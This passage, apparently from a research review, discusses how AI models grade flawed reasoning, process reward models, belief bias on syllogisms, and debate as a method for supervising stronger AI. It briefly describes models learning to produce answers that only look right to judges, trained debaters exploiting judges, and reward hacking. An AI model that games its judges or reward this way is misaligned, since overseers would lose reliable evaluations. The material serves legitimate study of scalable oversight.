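- Missing reasoning (228): they removed a step that the solution needed.
- Circular reasoning (256): an AI model, Gemini 3 Flash, rewrote the solution in pompous language that asserts the answer instead of deriving it.

They checked all 1,001 by hand. For comparison, they used 861 sound solutions with right answers and 861 flawed solutions with wrong answers, which Gemini also wrote.

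Nine reasoning models marked the solutions from 0 to 3, with 3 reserved for flawless work. Their instructions were to judge whether the reasoning was valid, and included six marked examples. Any mark below 3 counted as catching the flaw, so a model could treat a flaw as minor, give a 2, and still be counted right.

The models solved at least 94.7% of the original problems. They gave full marks to between 90.5% and 96.6% of the sound solutions and caught at least 97.4% of the flawed ones with wrong answers. They were much worse at catching flawed solutions that had right answers. The table shows five of the models and a group of human markers. Its last column gives the likelihood ratio, comparing sound solutions with flawed ones that had right answers.

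| Evaluator | Flawed solutions caught (right answer) | Likelihood ratio of full marks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT o1 | 25.2% | 1.2 to 1.3 |
| GPT 5 | 51.6% | 1.9 to 2.0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 53.7% | 2.0 to 2.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 78.9% | 4.3 to 4.6 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 83.4% | 5.5 to 5.8 |
| 195 people (easier problems) | 74.5% | 3.3 |

If half the solutions with right answers were flawed in these ways, full marks from GPT o1 would raise the chance that a solution was sound from 50% to about 55%, and full marks from Claude Fable 5 would raise it to about 85%. No model gave full marks to more than 2.6% of flawed solutions with wrong answers, so sound solutions were at least about 35 times as likely as these to get full marks.

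The people in the last row were Americans recruited online, with at least a secondary education. Each solved three problems and marked nine solutions. They solved 80.8% of the problems and caught 74.5% of the flawed solutions that reached the right answer. That gap is about 6 points, compared with roughly 70 for GPT o1. The people marked faster than they solved, whereas the models wrote more when marking these flawed solutions than when solving problems.

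People's advantage over most of the models is smaller than it looks, because people graded only problems from the easier set, and the models also did better on that set than on the harder one. People were close to chance at noticing a missing step, and they took marks off 17% of the sound solutions, more than any of the models did.

The comparison between right and wrong answers is also imperfect because the solutions with wrong answers contained different mistakes, such as bad arithmetic, which may be easier to spot than a missing line. Gemini's writing style could also have made those solutions easier to detect. When Sun and colleagues had Gemini imitate the style of the original solutions, Claude Opus 4.7's detection rate fell from 97.4% to 88.8%, though the other four models they retested still caught at least 93%. So style explains little of the difference, but the kind of mistake might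 explain more.

### Sixty toy vehicles

In one problem, Jeff has 60 toy vehicles, with twice as many cars as trucks, and the pupil must find the number of trucks. The spoiled solution invokes a "Principle of Quantifiable Equilibrium" and gives the number of trucks as "axiomatically mandated to be 20". GPT 6 Astra gave it full marks. In explaining the grade, it dismissed the invented principles as unnecessary, wrote out t + 2t = 60, where t is the number of trucks, and solved this to get t = 20. It credited the pupil with equivalent reasoning, although the pupil had neither written nor solved the equation.

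The example is a little less damning than it first appears, because the wordy solution does include the equation in words: 20 is the number that, when doubled for the cars, makes up the 60. Since 20 satisfies this equation, a generous teacher might say that the pupil had checked the answer without deriving it. But the instructions were to mark the reasoning strictly, and full marks were supposed to mean there was nothing wrong with it.

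Sun and colleagues had another model, Claude Haiku 5.5, classify the markers' written reasoning, or a summary of it where the developer keeps the full text private. Haiku recorded whether each marker solved the problem first or followed the pupil's steps, and how it handled the flaw. "Blind endorsement" meant missing the flaw completely. "Forced rationalisation" meant noticing something odd and inventing an excuse for it, which is how Haiku classified the toy-truck case. Markers often solved the problem themselves and then compared answers. They frequently missed or excused flaws when the pupil's answer was right, but the excuses largely disappeared when it was wrong.

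This evidence is suggestive at best. Haiku's labels agreed with human labels on only about three-quarters of the 100 cases that Sun and colleagues checked. Haiku's instructions also defined "solving first" to include failing to look properly at the pupil's steps, so the link between the two was partly built in. A model's written reasoning also may not show what determined its verdict.

*C2-Faith* (2026) found similar excuses in what OpenAI's o4-mini wrote when it judged altered steps in solutions. It wrote things like "does not follow" when it caught an alteration, but when it missed one, it tended to write that the step "directly follows" without really checking. It did better when the altered step contained something concrete, like a fraction or a square root, and worse when the step was mostly procedural words such as "let" or "substitute".

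A model can also point out a flaw and still give the wrong verdict. Yang and Wang (2026), in *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem*, gave three models physically impossible engineering problems. In 12 of 90 replies, the model failed to reject the problem. In 11 of those 12, it pointed out the flaw and answered a corrected version, but still reported the original as "solved".

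Yang and Wang later retested four models from one provider, letting them answer "flawed" instead of "cannot solve" and asking them to explain the defect. Three of the four rejected significantly more of the impossible problems, but three also solved fewer of the valid ones. Some of these failures may therefore come from how a model reports what it finds, and fixing them can make the model reject good work.

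### Looking inside the models

To find out what happens before a model gives its verdict, Sun and colleagues examined four smaller or older models that anyone can download and inspect: GPT-oss-20B and three versions of Qwen3. These models showed the same weakness as the closed models when marking, but it is unknown whether they fail for the same reasons.

A language model breaks text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through many layers. At each layer it represents every token as a long list of numbers, called activations. A probe is a simple statistical classifier that researchers train on those numbers to predict something about the text, such as whether a solution is sound. If the probe is accurate on solutions it hasn't seen, the activations contain that information in an easily readable form, though the model may not use it.

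Sun and colleagues trained a probe to distinguish sound solutions that a model had passed from flawed solutions that it had rejected. In GPT-oss-20B, the probe was about 89% accurate on new examples of both kinds, but less than 50% accurate on flawed solutions that the model had passed. The researchers interpret this to mean that a right answer corrupts the model's internal representation of bad reasoning.

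The probe may instead have learned only to predict the model's verdict, because in its training examples the soundness of the solution always matched that verdict. Such a probe would be wrong about every flawed solution the model had passed. Sun and colleagues also trained a probe on data that included those solutions, and in GPT-oss-20B its accuracy on them was still near chance. This is better evidence, though the average may hide differences between types of flaw. GPT-oss-20B caught only 23% of solutions with shuffled steps, but a probe of its activations detected 84%. It caught 68% of solutions with missing premises, and the probe detected 66%. The model seems to have had information about the shuffled steps that didn't affect its verdict, but much less about the missing premises.

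Patching, unlike probing, changes a model's activations to see how they affect its output. Sun and colleagues took flawed solutions that a model had passed and copied each one with the answer raised by one, from 20 to 21, for example. They ran the model on the copy and saved its activations at the answer. Then they ran it on the original and replaced the activations at the answer with the saved ones. The text still ended in the right answer, but the model processed that answer as if it were wrong.

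The final answer clearly affects the verdict. Patching every layer reversed 52% to 86% of the verdicts, depending on the model, and changing the number in the text reversed about as many (51% to 87%). Patching only the layer where the probe worked best reversed 14% to 47%.

It's less clear that these models had overlooked the flaws because the answer was right, since the wrong answer is a new mistake. In one case, GPT-oss-20B had passed empty reasoning that was supposed to simplify an algebraic expression. After patching, it rejected the solution because the answer had 22a⁵ instead of 21a⁵, but its output still didn't mention the empty reasoning. A grader who checked every line but forgave gaps would also have changed their verdict.

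The same difficulty is clearer in the missing-premise solutions. Those problems lack a necessary fact, so a marker should have no answer of its own to compare with the pupil's. Yet patching reversed 40% to 60% of the verdicts on them, presumably because the last line no longer followed from the lines above. A fairer test would remove the answer instead of replacing it with a wrong one. Researchers would have to remove it from the whole solution, because it often appears in the body as well.

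Between 14% and 48% of the verdicts survived patching, so a right answer can't be the only reason that markers pass flawed work. Persuasive writing may be another. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026) found that fluent reasoning easily swayed weak AI judges into accepting wrong answers, and that even strong judges were vulnerable to well-written but misleading reasoning.

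### How strict a marker should be

Some of the flaws would not trouble many teachers. In one problem, Henry makes a 60-mile bike trip, stopping first after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end. The pupil works out that 40 miles remain after the first stop, then says that the stops are 25 miles apart without showing the subtraction, 40 − 15 = 25. DeepSeek R1 gave full marks on the grounds that the pupil must have done the subtraction "internally". That was a guess, but most teachers would probably assume the same.

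Shuffled steps are also debatable as a flaw, because a reader can often put them back in order. GPT-5.4 passed one jumbled solution after commenting that the order was "not ideal". But its instructions included an example of a jumbled solution with a mark of 1, so it failed to apply the standard it had been given, even if its own standard was reasonable. This part of the test measures how well a model follows a marking scheme as well as how well it judges reasoning.

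The models were much better at catching circular reasoning, where the reader can't as easily fill in what the pupil left out. A right answer seems to mislead markers most when they can repair the argument themselves and do so without being asked. This may not matter much to a teacher checking whether a child understands fractions, but it matters more in research review, because the missing step may be one that nobody knows how to take.

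Formal logic avoids the dispute about strictness because it has an exact standard for what counts as a gap. *LogicGraph* (2026) checked proofs with a program that accepts a step only if it follows from the cited rules and facts. In one proof, a model concluded "Controlled" from "Operational" and "Dispensers" without citing the rule that connects them. The program rejected the step, but the AI judges accepted it, apparently supplying the missing rule themselves. This is only one example, but it shows the same kind of failure outside school mathematics.

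Another option is to use plainly wrong explanations instead of incomplete ones. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) describes a test in which one model gives the correct answer with a deliberately wrong explanation, and an evaluator judges whether the answer and the explanation are both right.

### Models trained to score each step

One would expect process reward models to do better, because they are trained to score each step of a solution. Their scores let developers reward good reasoning as well as right answers during training.

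Right answers with bad reasoning are common enough to be worth catching. *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (2026) examined 10,734 pieces of reasoning from three small models and judged the reasoning flawed behind 50% to 69% of the correct answers, depending on the model. These percentages also depend on the threshold for "flawed". *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) sorted the failures of a small model trained on outcomes into six kinds. One was the "miracle step", where the model jumps to a crucial result or to the answer with no intelligible connection to the earlier steps. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) warns that models that learn from their own solutions may appear to be learning to reason when they are only reproducing right answers.

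Sun and colleagues tested three process reward models and another model built for judging. The models caught 42% to 68% of the flawed solutions with right answers, but only 18% to 49% of those with a missing step. One of the process reward models, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, passed 79% of sound solutions and 32% of flawed ones with right answers, so a sound solution was about 2.5 times as likely to pass. A sound solution was about 13 times as likely to pass as a flawed one with a wrong answer. When the model passed a flawed solution, its step scores looked just like those for sound solutions.

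The way developers train these models may explain part of this. Having people mark every step is expensive, so many developers use Monte Carlo estimation, which relies on repeated random trials. They stop a solution after a given step, have an AI model finish it many times, and score the step by how often the model reaches the right answer. In Henry's problem, a capable model that continues from "25 miles" will nearly always finish with 25, so the step gets a near-perfect score although the pupil never justified it. Gaps in the reasoning become harder to detect from the score as the model gets better at recovering from them. As *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) puts it, the estimate "remains anchored to the final target".

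*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) notes that researchers sometimes define process reward models as predicting whether a partial solution will eventually reach the right answer. Such models are not meant to judge whether a step is correct. Their scores are useful for steering a model towards right answers, but will mislead anyone who reads them as marks for reasoning.

Sun and colleagues did not test their conjecture that the training method is the cause. They also suggest that the models may give too little weight to what came before a step, which would explain why the models pass a correct calculation that uses an unstated fact. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) proposes that the cause is an excess of good steps in the training data. Even solutions that go wrong usually begin with several good steps, so the model learns to accept steps too readily. This would produce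 false passes whether or not the final answer was right.

### The same weakness on syllogisms

The results on belief bias in AI models look different. Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh (2026) gave 14 models 160 syllogisms in *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives*. One invalid example was: "All things with an engine need oil; cars need oil; therefore, cars have engines." The researchers compared each model's accuracy when logic and belief agreed (a valid argument for a believable conclusion, or an invalid argument for an unbelievable one) with its accuracy when they conflicted.

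On average, the models did 10.8 points better when logic and belief agreed. The gap was 46.9 points for Llama 3.2 3B, one of the smallest models, but between 0.8 and 1.9 points for the four most accurate. The much larger Llama 3.3 70B still had a gap of 31.6 points. Two models did better when logic and belief conflicted.

The large gaps are less impressive than they seem. Half the syllogisms used made-up words such as "blargs", and Poddar and colleagues counted their conclusions as unbelievable. As a result, 64 of the 82 syllogisms where logic and belief supposedly agree are invalid, compared with 20 of the 78 where they conflict. A model that called everything invalid would score 78% on the first group and 26% on the second, a gap of 52 points, even though belief played no part in its answers. Llama 3.2 3B came close to this, accepting only 16% of the valid syllogisms. The two models with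 negative gaps did the opposite, accepting about nine in ten of the valid syllogisms along with many invalid ones.

The tiny gaps are more trustworthy because the four models that had them were at least 97% accurate on both groups. So the strongest models in this test seem to have been nearly free of belief bias, while the weaker models' figures also reflect a general tendency to say yes or no.

Bertolazzi and colleagues used a better-balanced set of 1,280 syllogisms and compared valid arguments only with each other, and likewise for invalid ones, which largely cancels out such a tendency. They still found a bias toward plausible conclusions. When Qwen2.5-32B answered immediately, it accepted every valid argument with a plausible conclusion and 32.5% of the invalid ones, a likelihood ratio of about 3. When the conclusion was implausible, it accepted 61% of valid arguments and 2% of invalid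 ones, a ratio of about 31. As in the human experiments, its acceptance was much weaker evidence of validity when the conclusion was plausible.

Reasoning step by step raised the ratio for plausible conclusions from 3 to about 7, and for another model, Qwen3-14B, from about 11 to over 100. But the models' internal representations of validity and plausibility stayed as similar as before. Bertolazzi and colleagues measured this with cosine similarity, which is 1 when two patterns point the same way and 0 when they are unrelated. It was between about 0.5 and 0.6 for these two models, but close to zero when they compared validity with an unrelated idea, such as harmlessness. Step-by-step reasoning seems to compensate for the overlap without removing it. Bertolazzi and colleagues suspect that the overlap comes from training text, where valid arguments usually have true premises and so rarely lead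 to false conclusions.

### Why one test looks nearly solved

GPT-oss-20B took both tests, so differences in model quality alone don't explain the contrast. It judged 99.5% of Poddar and colleagues' syllogisms correctly, with a gap of 0.8 points between the two groups. When marking school mathematics, it caught 23% of the shuffled solutions and 41% of those with a missing step.

The most likely explanation is that solving the problem is enough to judge a syllogism but not a pupil's working in maths. A model can tell whether a syllogism is valid by working out what follows from the two premises, without considering whether the conclusion is true. Solving a maths problem gives the model only the answer, which is little help in judging the pupil's reasoning. A model trained to solve problems will therefore do well on syllogisms, but the same approach can lead it to accept bad working in maths.

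The flaws also differ in whether a charitable reader can repair them. Such a reader can easily supply a missing subtraction, but can't make the premises of an invalid syllogism support its conclusion.

This explanation predicts that belief bias will return when a model has no reliable procedure to follow, and some evidence supports this. *DERELAB* (2026) tested models on rules that allow exceptions and examined how they revised their conclusions when new evidence conflicted with them. It found significant confirmation bias in 17 of 19 combinations of model and task, although extended reasoning suppressed the bias in one model, Qwen3-32B.

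Even on syllogisms, reasoning step by step does not always stop models from favoring plausible conclusions over valid ones. *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models often wrote out logical-looking steps and still ended with the plausible conclusion, despite instructions to ignore plausibility.

*Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wan, Jia and Li, 2025) may help explain why models pass bad reasoning when the answer is right. Wan, Jia and Li measured how strongly three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) favoured each answer to a multiple-choice question before reasoning about it. Their closest analysis was of Mistral-7B on everyday common-sense questions. The more strongly it favoured an answer at the start, the shorter its reasoning was, the fewer reasons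 it gave against the alternatives, and the more likely it was to settle on that answer.

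## Debate before judges who already hold a view

A reviewer who likes a conclusion tends not to look for faults in the argument for it. One remedy is to have someone else look for them, as courts do with opposing lawyers. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed doing this with AI models in the paper *AI safety via debate*. Two equally capable models argue for opposite answers to a question, and a judge, who may be a person or a weaker model, decides which answer is right.

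The proposal is meant for questions that the judge could not settle alone. Developers want to supervise AI systems that know more than their supervisors, and to train those systems on the supervisors' verdicts. A model that is rewarded whenever a judge accepts its answer may learn to write answers that merely look right. In a debate, an equally able opponent has an incentive to point out the flaws in those answers. Proponents hope that lies are harder to defend than to expose, so a judge who hears both sides will usually reach the truth.

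Experiments usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single consultant argues for one answer to a judge. In many of these experiments, the consultant has to argue for the wrong answer half the time. Ordinary peer review is closer to consultancy than to debate, because the referee reads one side's case.

### Why the judge has to answer first

A judge's accuracy after a debate can be high even if the debate didn't improve it. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, had people and AI models answer questions about science and technology before and after judging a debate on them. The AI model Claude Sonnet 4 was more accurate than the people after the debates, but its accuracy had fallen from 85.3% to 78.9%, while theirs had risen from 41.3% to 57.6%.

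Asking a separate group of judges the questions without a debate would also show that Claude could answer most of them correctly, but it would give only an average. Recording each judge's own view before the debate shows which judges changed their minds and in which direction, and so whether the debate corrected mistaken judges, misled correct ones, or did both equally often and left the average unchanged.

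Judges who keep their initial view are harder to interpret, because they may have weighed both sides and found their own stronger, or they may have ignored both. Even a judge who moves to the right answer hasn't necessarily recognised the better argument. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, models debated moral and other subjective questions. The models won more often when they argued for the view they had given beforehand, but another model that compared their arguments in pairs rated those against the debater's own view as better.

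The experiments below measure whether judges move towards the truth. Such movement is good evidence that the arguments had some effect, but only indirect evidence that the judges could tell good arguments from bad. Evans and colleagues tested this more directly with syllogisms by holding the answer fixed and varying the quality of the argument, which none of the experiments below did.

### A consultant who takes the judge's side

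Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested debate on COVID-19, a subject on which people had strong opinions. They recruited 34 people with mainstream views and 34 sceptics, and asked them to judge factual claims, such as whether homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical ones. The judges first recorded an answer and how confident they were. Then they questioned either two copies of GPT-4o arguing for opposite answers, or one copy arguing for an answer chosen at random. The models had sources to cite, and each session lasted three rounds.

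The judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% over 448 debates and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% over 448 consultancies. Before the debates, a judge's general outlook made surprisingly little difference to accuracy, with the mainstream group right 64.2% of the time and the sceptics 62.0%. The judge's first answer to the claim is therefore a more useful measure of prior belief than general outlook.

What happened in a consultancy depended heavily on whether the consultant took the judge's side. Rahman and colleagues' figures give these rates:

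| Consultant's position | Sessions | Judge ended up accepting it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same as the judge's, and right | 135 | 89.6% |
| Same as the judge's, and wrong | 90 | 81.1% |
| Opposite to the judge's, and right | 83 | 74.7% |
| Opposite to the judge's, and wrong | 140 | 50.7% |

When the consultant argued for a judge's mistaken view, the judge abandoned it in only 17 of 90 sessions (18.9%). Judges who already agreed with the consultant were almost as likely to accept a wrong answer as a right one, so the likelihood ratio was about 1.1. If the consultant is right half the time, acceptance by such a judge raises the chance that the answer is right from 50% to 52%. For judges who started out disagreeing, the ratio was about 1.5, and acceptance raised the chance to 60%. As with the syllogisms, acceptance was stronger evidence when the judge had initially disagreed, but it was weak evidence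 in both cases.

In Rahman and colleagues' study, judges whose only adviser was a consultant switched to its side in about 60% of the sessions in which it contradicted them. Slightly more than half of those switches were mistakes. These results suggest the opposite of the paper's claim that disagreement from a consultant frequently triggered resistance.

Overall, judges who started out wrong were about as likely to end up right after a debate (about 45%) as after a consultancy (46%). These two figures are worked back from the published percentages. But judges who started out right were less likely to be talked out of the correct answer in a debate (15%) than in a consultancy (31%).

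But the 46% is an average of two very different situations. Consultancy corrected 75% of mistaken judges when the consultant opposed their view and 19% when the consultant supported it. A referee reading a flawed paper whose conclusion they like is in the second situation, where debate did much better because one side always opposes the judge's view. Debate helped confident judges less, correcting 33% of mistaken judges whose initial confidence was above 70 on a scale of 0 to 100, compared with 62% of those below 40.

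Consultancy also left judges too sure of their verdicts. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between a judge's stated confidence and the truth, so lower is better. Judges scored 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after consultancies. A judge who always said "50%" would have scored 0.25.

The researchers also tested AI judges, using versions of GPT-4o instructed to imitate the human participants. These judges were right 78.5% of the time after debates, compared with 70.1% for the people. We can't tell from the models' final accuracy alone whether they learned more from the debates or already knew more about COVID-19.

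### People who changed their minds

Carro and colleagues picked subjects that few people know much about, such as supersonic aircraft, quantum computers and mirror molecules. They first asked the judge about a general belief, such as whether anyone has built aircraft that reliably fly faster than sound. Then they asked the judge to choose between two specific statements. One was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. The other was that the country paid for research into them and concluded they weren't viable. A judge who thinks supersonic aircraft never existed will probably choose the second.

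Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then argued the matter over three short rounds. One side brought up Concorde, which began carrying passengers in 1976. The other replied, "You cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist."

Of the 92 people who read a debate and judged it alone, 41.3% were right beforehand and 57.6% afterwards. Nineteen switched from the wrong answer to the right one, and four switched the other way. If those 23 people had switched at random, only 13 or 14 would have moved to the right answer, so the debates evidently had an effect. Accuracy rose from 20.0% to 44.4% among people with a mistaken general belief, and from 61.7% to 70.2% among those with a correct one. Neither change was statistically significant by itself, and people with a mistaken belief were still less accurate after the debate than if they had guessed by tossing a coin.

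Consultancy didn't improve accuracy. Among the 80 people who questioned a single adviser, accuracy went from 51% to 49%, while average confidence rose from 57 to 73.

The gain of 16 points is probably on the high side. Two more groups read the same kind of debate and recorded a verdict before discussing it with others. Accuracy rose by 11 points in one group of 127 people and by 4 points in the other, of 105. Across all three groups, 58 people moved to the right answer and 25 to the wrong one, which raised accuracy from 48% to 59%, still a useful improvement.

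Carro and colleagues also tested whether people had revised their general belief or only their answer to the question debated. Another 89 people answered one question before a debate and a different question on the same topic after it. They were right 50.6% of the time before the debate and 58.4% after it, but the later figure was not significantly better than chance.

### Models told what to believe

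The AI judges already knew most of the answers, so there were few mistaken beliefs for a debate to correct. Carro and colleagues therefore told a model in its instructions that it held either the true or the false general belief about a topic, and that it should "respond authentically from this perspective". The table shows how often each model chose the right statement before and after the debate.

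| Judge | No belief supplied | Correct belief supplied | Mistaken belief supplied |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% → 78.9% | 91.4% → 93.4% | 13.1% → 8.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% → 90.4% | 86.4% → 99.5% | 16.7% → 5.6% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% → 84.8% | 89.9% → 94.9% | 17.7% → 26.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% → 96.0% | 99.0% → 100% | 6.1% → 7.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% → 91.3% | 97.0% → 100% | 3.5% → 20.2% |

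The debates made Claude more accurate when its supplied belief was correct and less accurate when it was mistaken, so its average accuracy across both cases changed little, from 52.3% to 50.8%. One could predict Claude's answer from its supplied belief 89% of the time before the debate and 93% of the time afterwards.

Neither of Claude's two shifts was significant on its own, but both were larger, and significant, when the question after the debate was about a different part of the same topic. The same two shifts appeared in all seven experiments with panels of judges.

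GPT-5.2 became more entrenched than Claude did. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro did not become entrenched, since debate corrected some of their mistaken views as well as helping them when they started with the correct one. Gemini 2.5 Pro's average rose by 10 points. Gemini 3 Flash barely changed. So debate doesn't entrench AI judges in general, and the experiment doesn't explain why it entrenches some.

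With a single consultant, Claude behaved more like the people in Rahman and colleagues' study. Its accuracy fell from 92% to 75% when it already held a correct belief and rose from 11% to 21% when it held a mistaken one, because it tended to defer to the consultant. Debate may have had a different effect because it always includes an advocate for what the judge already thinks, so a judge looking for a reason to keep its view will find one in the transcript.

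Smaller models tended to favor the argument they read first, while Claude did not. With no belief supplied, Llama 3.1 8B picked the right statement 83% of the time when the argument for it came first and 42% of the time when it came second. For Gemma 3 4B the figures were 68% and 27%. A verdict that depends on the order of the arguments is weak evidence of their quality, whatever the judge believed beforehand. Carro and colleagues caught this only because they showed every debate in both orders.

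### Is a supplied belief like a real one?

A model that keeps a belief supplied in its instructions may simply be following them. The judges' prompts told them to rely only on the supplied belief and the debate, not their general knowledge, and to change their answer if the debate gave strong enough reasons. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that these instructions could be hard for a model to reconcile, and that some of the results may reflect how it resolved the conflict.

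In a rough comparison, the models gave up their own mistakes about as readily as people did, and supplied ones much less readily. With no belief supplied, the five models in the table gave 115 wrong answers before the debates, and the debates corrected 42 of them, or 37%. With a mistaken belief supplied, they gave 877 wrong answers, and the debates corrected 113, or 13%. The people in the three groups who judged debates changed 35% of their wrong answers.

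The comparison is imperfect because the models' own mistakes cover far fewer questions, and some may have been guesses rather than firm views. Others may not have been mistakes, because Carro and colleagues wrote the statements and no expert verified them. For example, their answer key marks as true the claim that 3D printing has "enabled the artificial fabrication of human organs", which is debatable. The supplied beliefs were also more consistent than human ones. Models gave the specific answer that fitted their general belief 87% of the time, compared with 67% for people.

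A model given a belief is therefore a reasonable stand-in for a reviewer who has been told what to conclude, such as an AI system whose instructions state the conclusion it is supposed to assess. But supplied beliefs probably exaggerate how strongly a model holds to what it learned in training. The column with no supplied belief is a better guide to that, and it shows one model improving significantly, one getting worse by an amount just short of significance, and three changing little.

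### Panels that talk it over

Adding judges could help by letting one judge's prejudice offset another's, but in Carro and colleagues' experiments the benefit depended on whether the judges talked. After reading a debate, people in small groups discussed it for up to ten minutes. Their accuracy barely changed (63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after), while their average confidence rose from 66 to 71. Counting votes without discussion did better. When the researchers sorted people who had read the same debate into groups of three after the fact, the majority's answer was right in 43.1% of groups before the debate and 62.5% after it.

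Each panel had three judges, all copies of Claude. Two were given one belief and the third was given the opposite. Once the panel began to deliberate, judges in the minority changed their answer 25.1% of the time and judges in the majority 8.2% of the time. When the panel had to agree on a verdict, the rate rose to 53.8% for the minority and fell to 5.1% for the majority.

Minority judges sometimes switched to the majority view, whether or not their own view was right. In the panels that didn't have to agree, 29.3% of the minority judges with a correct belief switched, as did 21.1% of those with a mistaken one. Carro and colleagues suggest that incorrect views may be more persuasive, but the difference was not statistically significant. The safer reading is that the judges switched because they were outnumbered. Lack of confidence does not explain the switching, since the correct minority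 judges had been slightly more confident than the mistaken ones.

The pressure to agree could turn a correct result into a wrong one. Panels with a correct majority were right 92.6% of the time after the debate and 81.9% after they were required to reach a consensus. Part of that drop may come from the scoring, which marked as wrong the 4% of panels that never agreed.

Mixed panels did better, as one might expect if copies of a single model make the same errors. When seven judges came from a pool of five models and had different personas, deliberation raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%, and judges in the minority switched sides more often when they were wrong than when they were right. Carro and colleagues varied the models and personas together, so either could explain the improvement.

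### Checking a claim or taking testimony

The debates so far depended on facts that a judge either knew or didn't. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, instead used problems where the judge had everything needed to check the answer. Some were programming exercises, and the rest were puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, where the solver must work out a rule from a few example grids and apply it to a new grid.

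One model, the proposer, wrote an answer and argued for it. In the debates, a critic then read the answer and decided whether to agree. The consultancies had no critic. A weaker model judged whether the answer was right. No model had to defend a position it considered wrong.

Debate reduced the judge's endorsements of wrong answers by 7 to 10 percentage points in three of the five pairings of debater and judge. Those points are a share of all answers, and the fall is much bigger as a share of wrong answers alone. The table gives approximate rates calculated from Elasky and colleagues' figures, and the likelihood ratio comparing right answers with wrong ones.

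| Debaters | Judge | Wrong answers endorsed, consultancy | Wrong answers endorsed, debate | Likelihood ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 49% | 22% | 2.0 → 4.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 70% | 47% | 1.4 → 2.1 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 61% | 33% | 1.6 → 2.9 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 42% | 42% | 2.2 → 2.3 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 38% | 43% | 2.2 → 2.1 |

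The first two rows are based on only 120 puzzles, and the others on about a thousand programming problems. The last row is the roughest comparison because its consultancies covered more problems than its debates.

Two things set the successful pairings apart. The critic was better than the judge alone at telling right answers from wrong ones, so the judge could gain by listening. The judge also treated the critic's statements as claims to check, while judges in the other two pairings tended to summarise them and then believe or disbelieve them.

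One programming task was to build a tree, a branching diagram of connected points, whose subtree sizes add up to a given total. (A point's subtree is that point and everything below it.) The proposer's program rejected a total only if it was smaller than the number of points. When the Qwen3.5-35B judge saw the program without a critic, it reran the examples from the problem statement and passed it. In the debate, the critic argued that the smallest possible total is higher than the program assumed. The judge worked this out for itself, then tried a case neither debater had mentioned. With three points, the smallest total is 3 + 1 + 1 = 5, but the program would accept a request for 3. The judge correctly rejected the program.

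The gpt-oss-20B judge missed a similar opportunity. The critic correctly said that a program would fail when the input was 0, although the critic was wrong about what the program would print. The judge drew up a table of test cases and wrote that the program handled 0 as a special case and printed 1, but nobody had run the program on that input. The program had no such special case and would have printed 4. The judge declared the critic mistaken and the program correct, with a confidence of 0.99.

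Elasky and colleagues measured how common this was by having Claude Opus read samples of the judges' correct verdicts and record whether the judge had done any checking of its own. In the three successful pairings, the judge had done so in at least 88% of full consultancies and 91% of full debates. In the gpt-oss pairing, the rate fell from 82% in consultancies to 31% in debates, and in the smaller Qwen pairing it fell from 67% to 53%. Having a critic apparently made these judges less likely to do their own checking. No person checked Claude's labels, but a consistent labelling error would not easily explain a drop that large.

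The checking rates matter because the scores alone can't rule out deference. In the successful pairings, the judge ended up about as accurate as the critic, as it would have if it had copied the critic's verdict every time. The five pairings also can't show which condition accounts for the successes, because both conditions held in the three successful pairings and both failed in the other two. The successful pairings also involved the most capable models.

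More checking isn't always better, either. In another debate, both debaters correctly agreed that a program was correct. The judge had been instructed to construct its own test, and it invented a bug that a line in the program specifically prevents. When Elasky and colleagues removed instructions of this kind for the larger Qwen pairing, the judge did better on consultancies and no worse on debates. Debate's advantage over consultancy fell from 14 points to 7 on a score that weighs right and wrong answers equally. With the original instructions but a stronger judge, the advantage was 3 points. Debate seems to help most when the judge would otherwise do badly.

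Most of the benefit came from the critic's first statement. In the successful pairings, judges who saw only that statement reached the same verdict as judges who saw the whole debate in 94% to 99% of cases. Adding a second consultant with its own answer to defend, instead of a critic, made no significant difference in one pairing and made the judge worse in another. An editor adapting debate for review could therefore skip the rebuttals and ask one independent, competent critic for specific objections that someone else can test.

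All of these debaters followed instructions and had not been trained to win. Trained debaters can learn to exploit a judge. However, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) found that a judge stayed reliable longer when the model in training faced a critic than when it argued alone.

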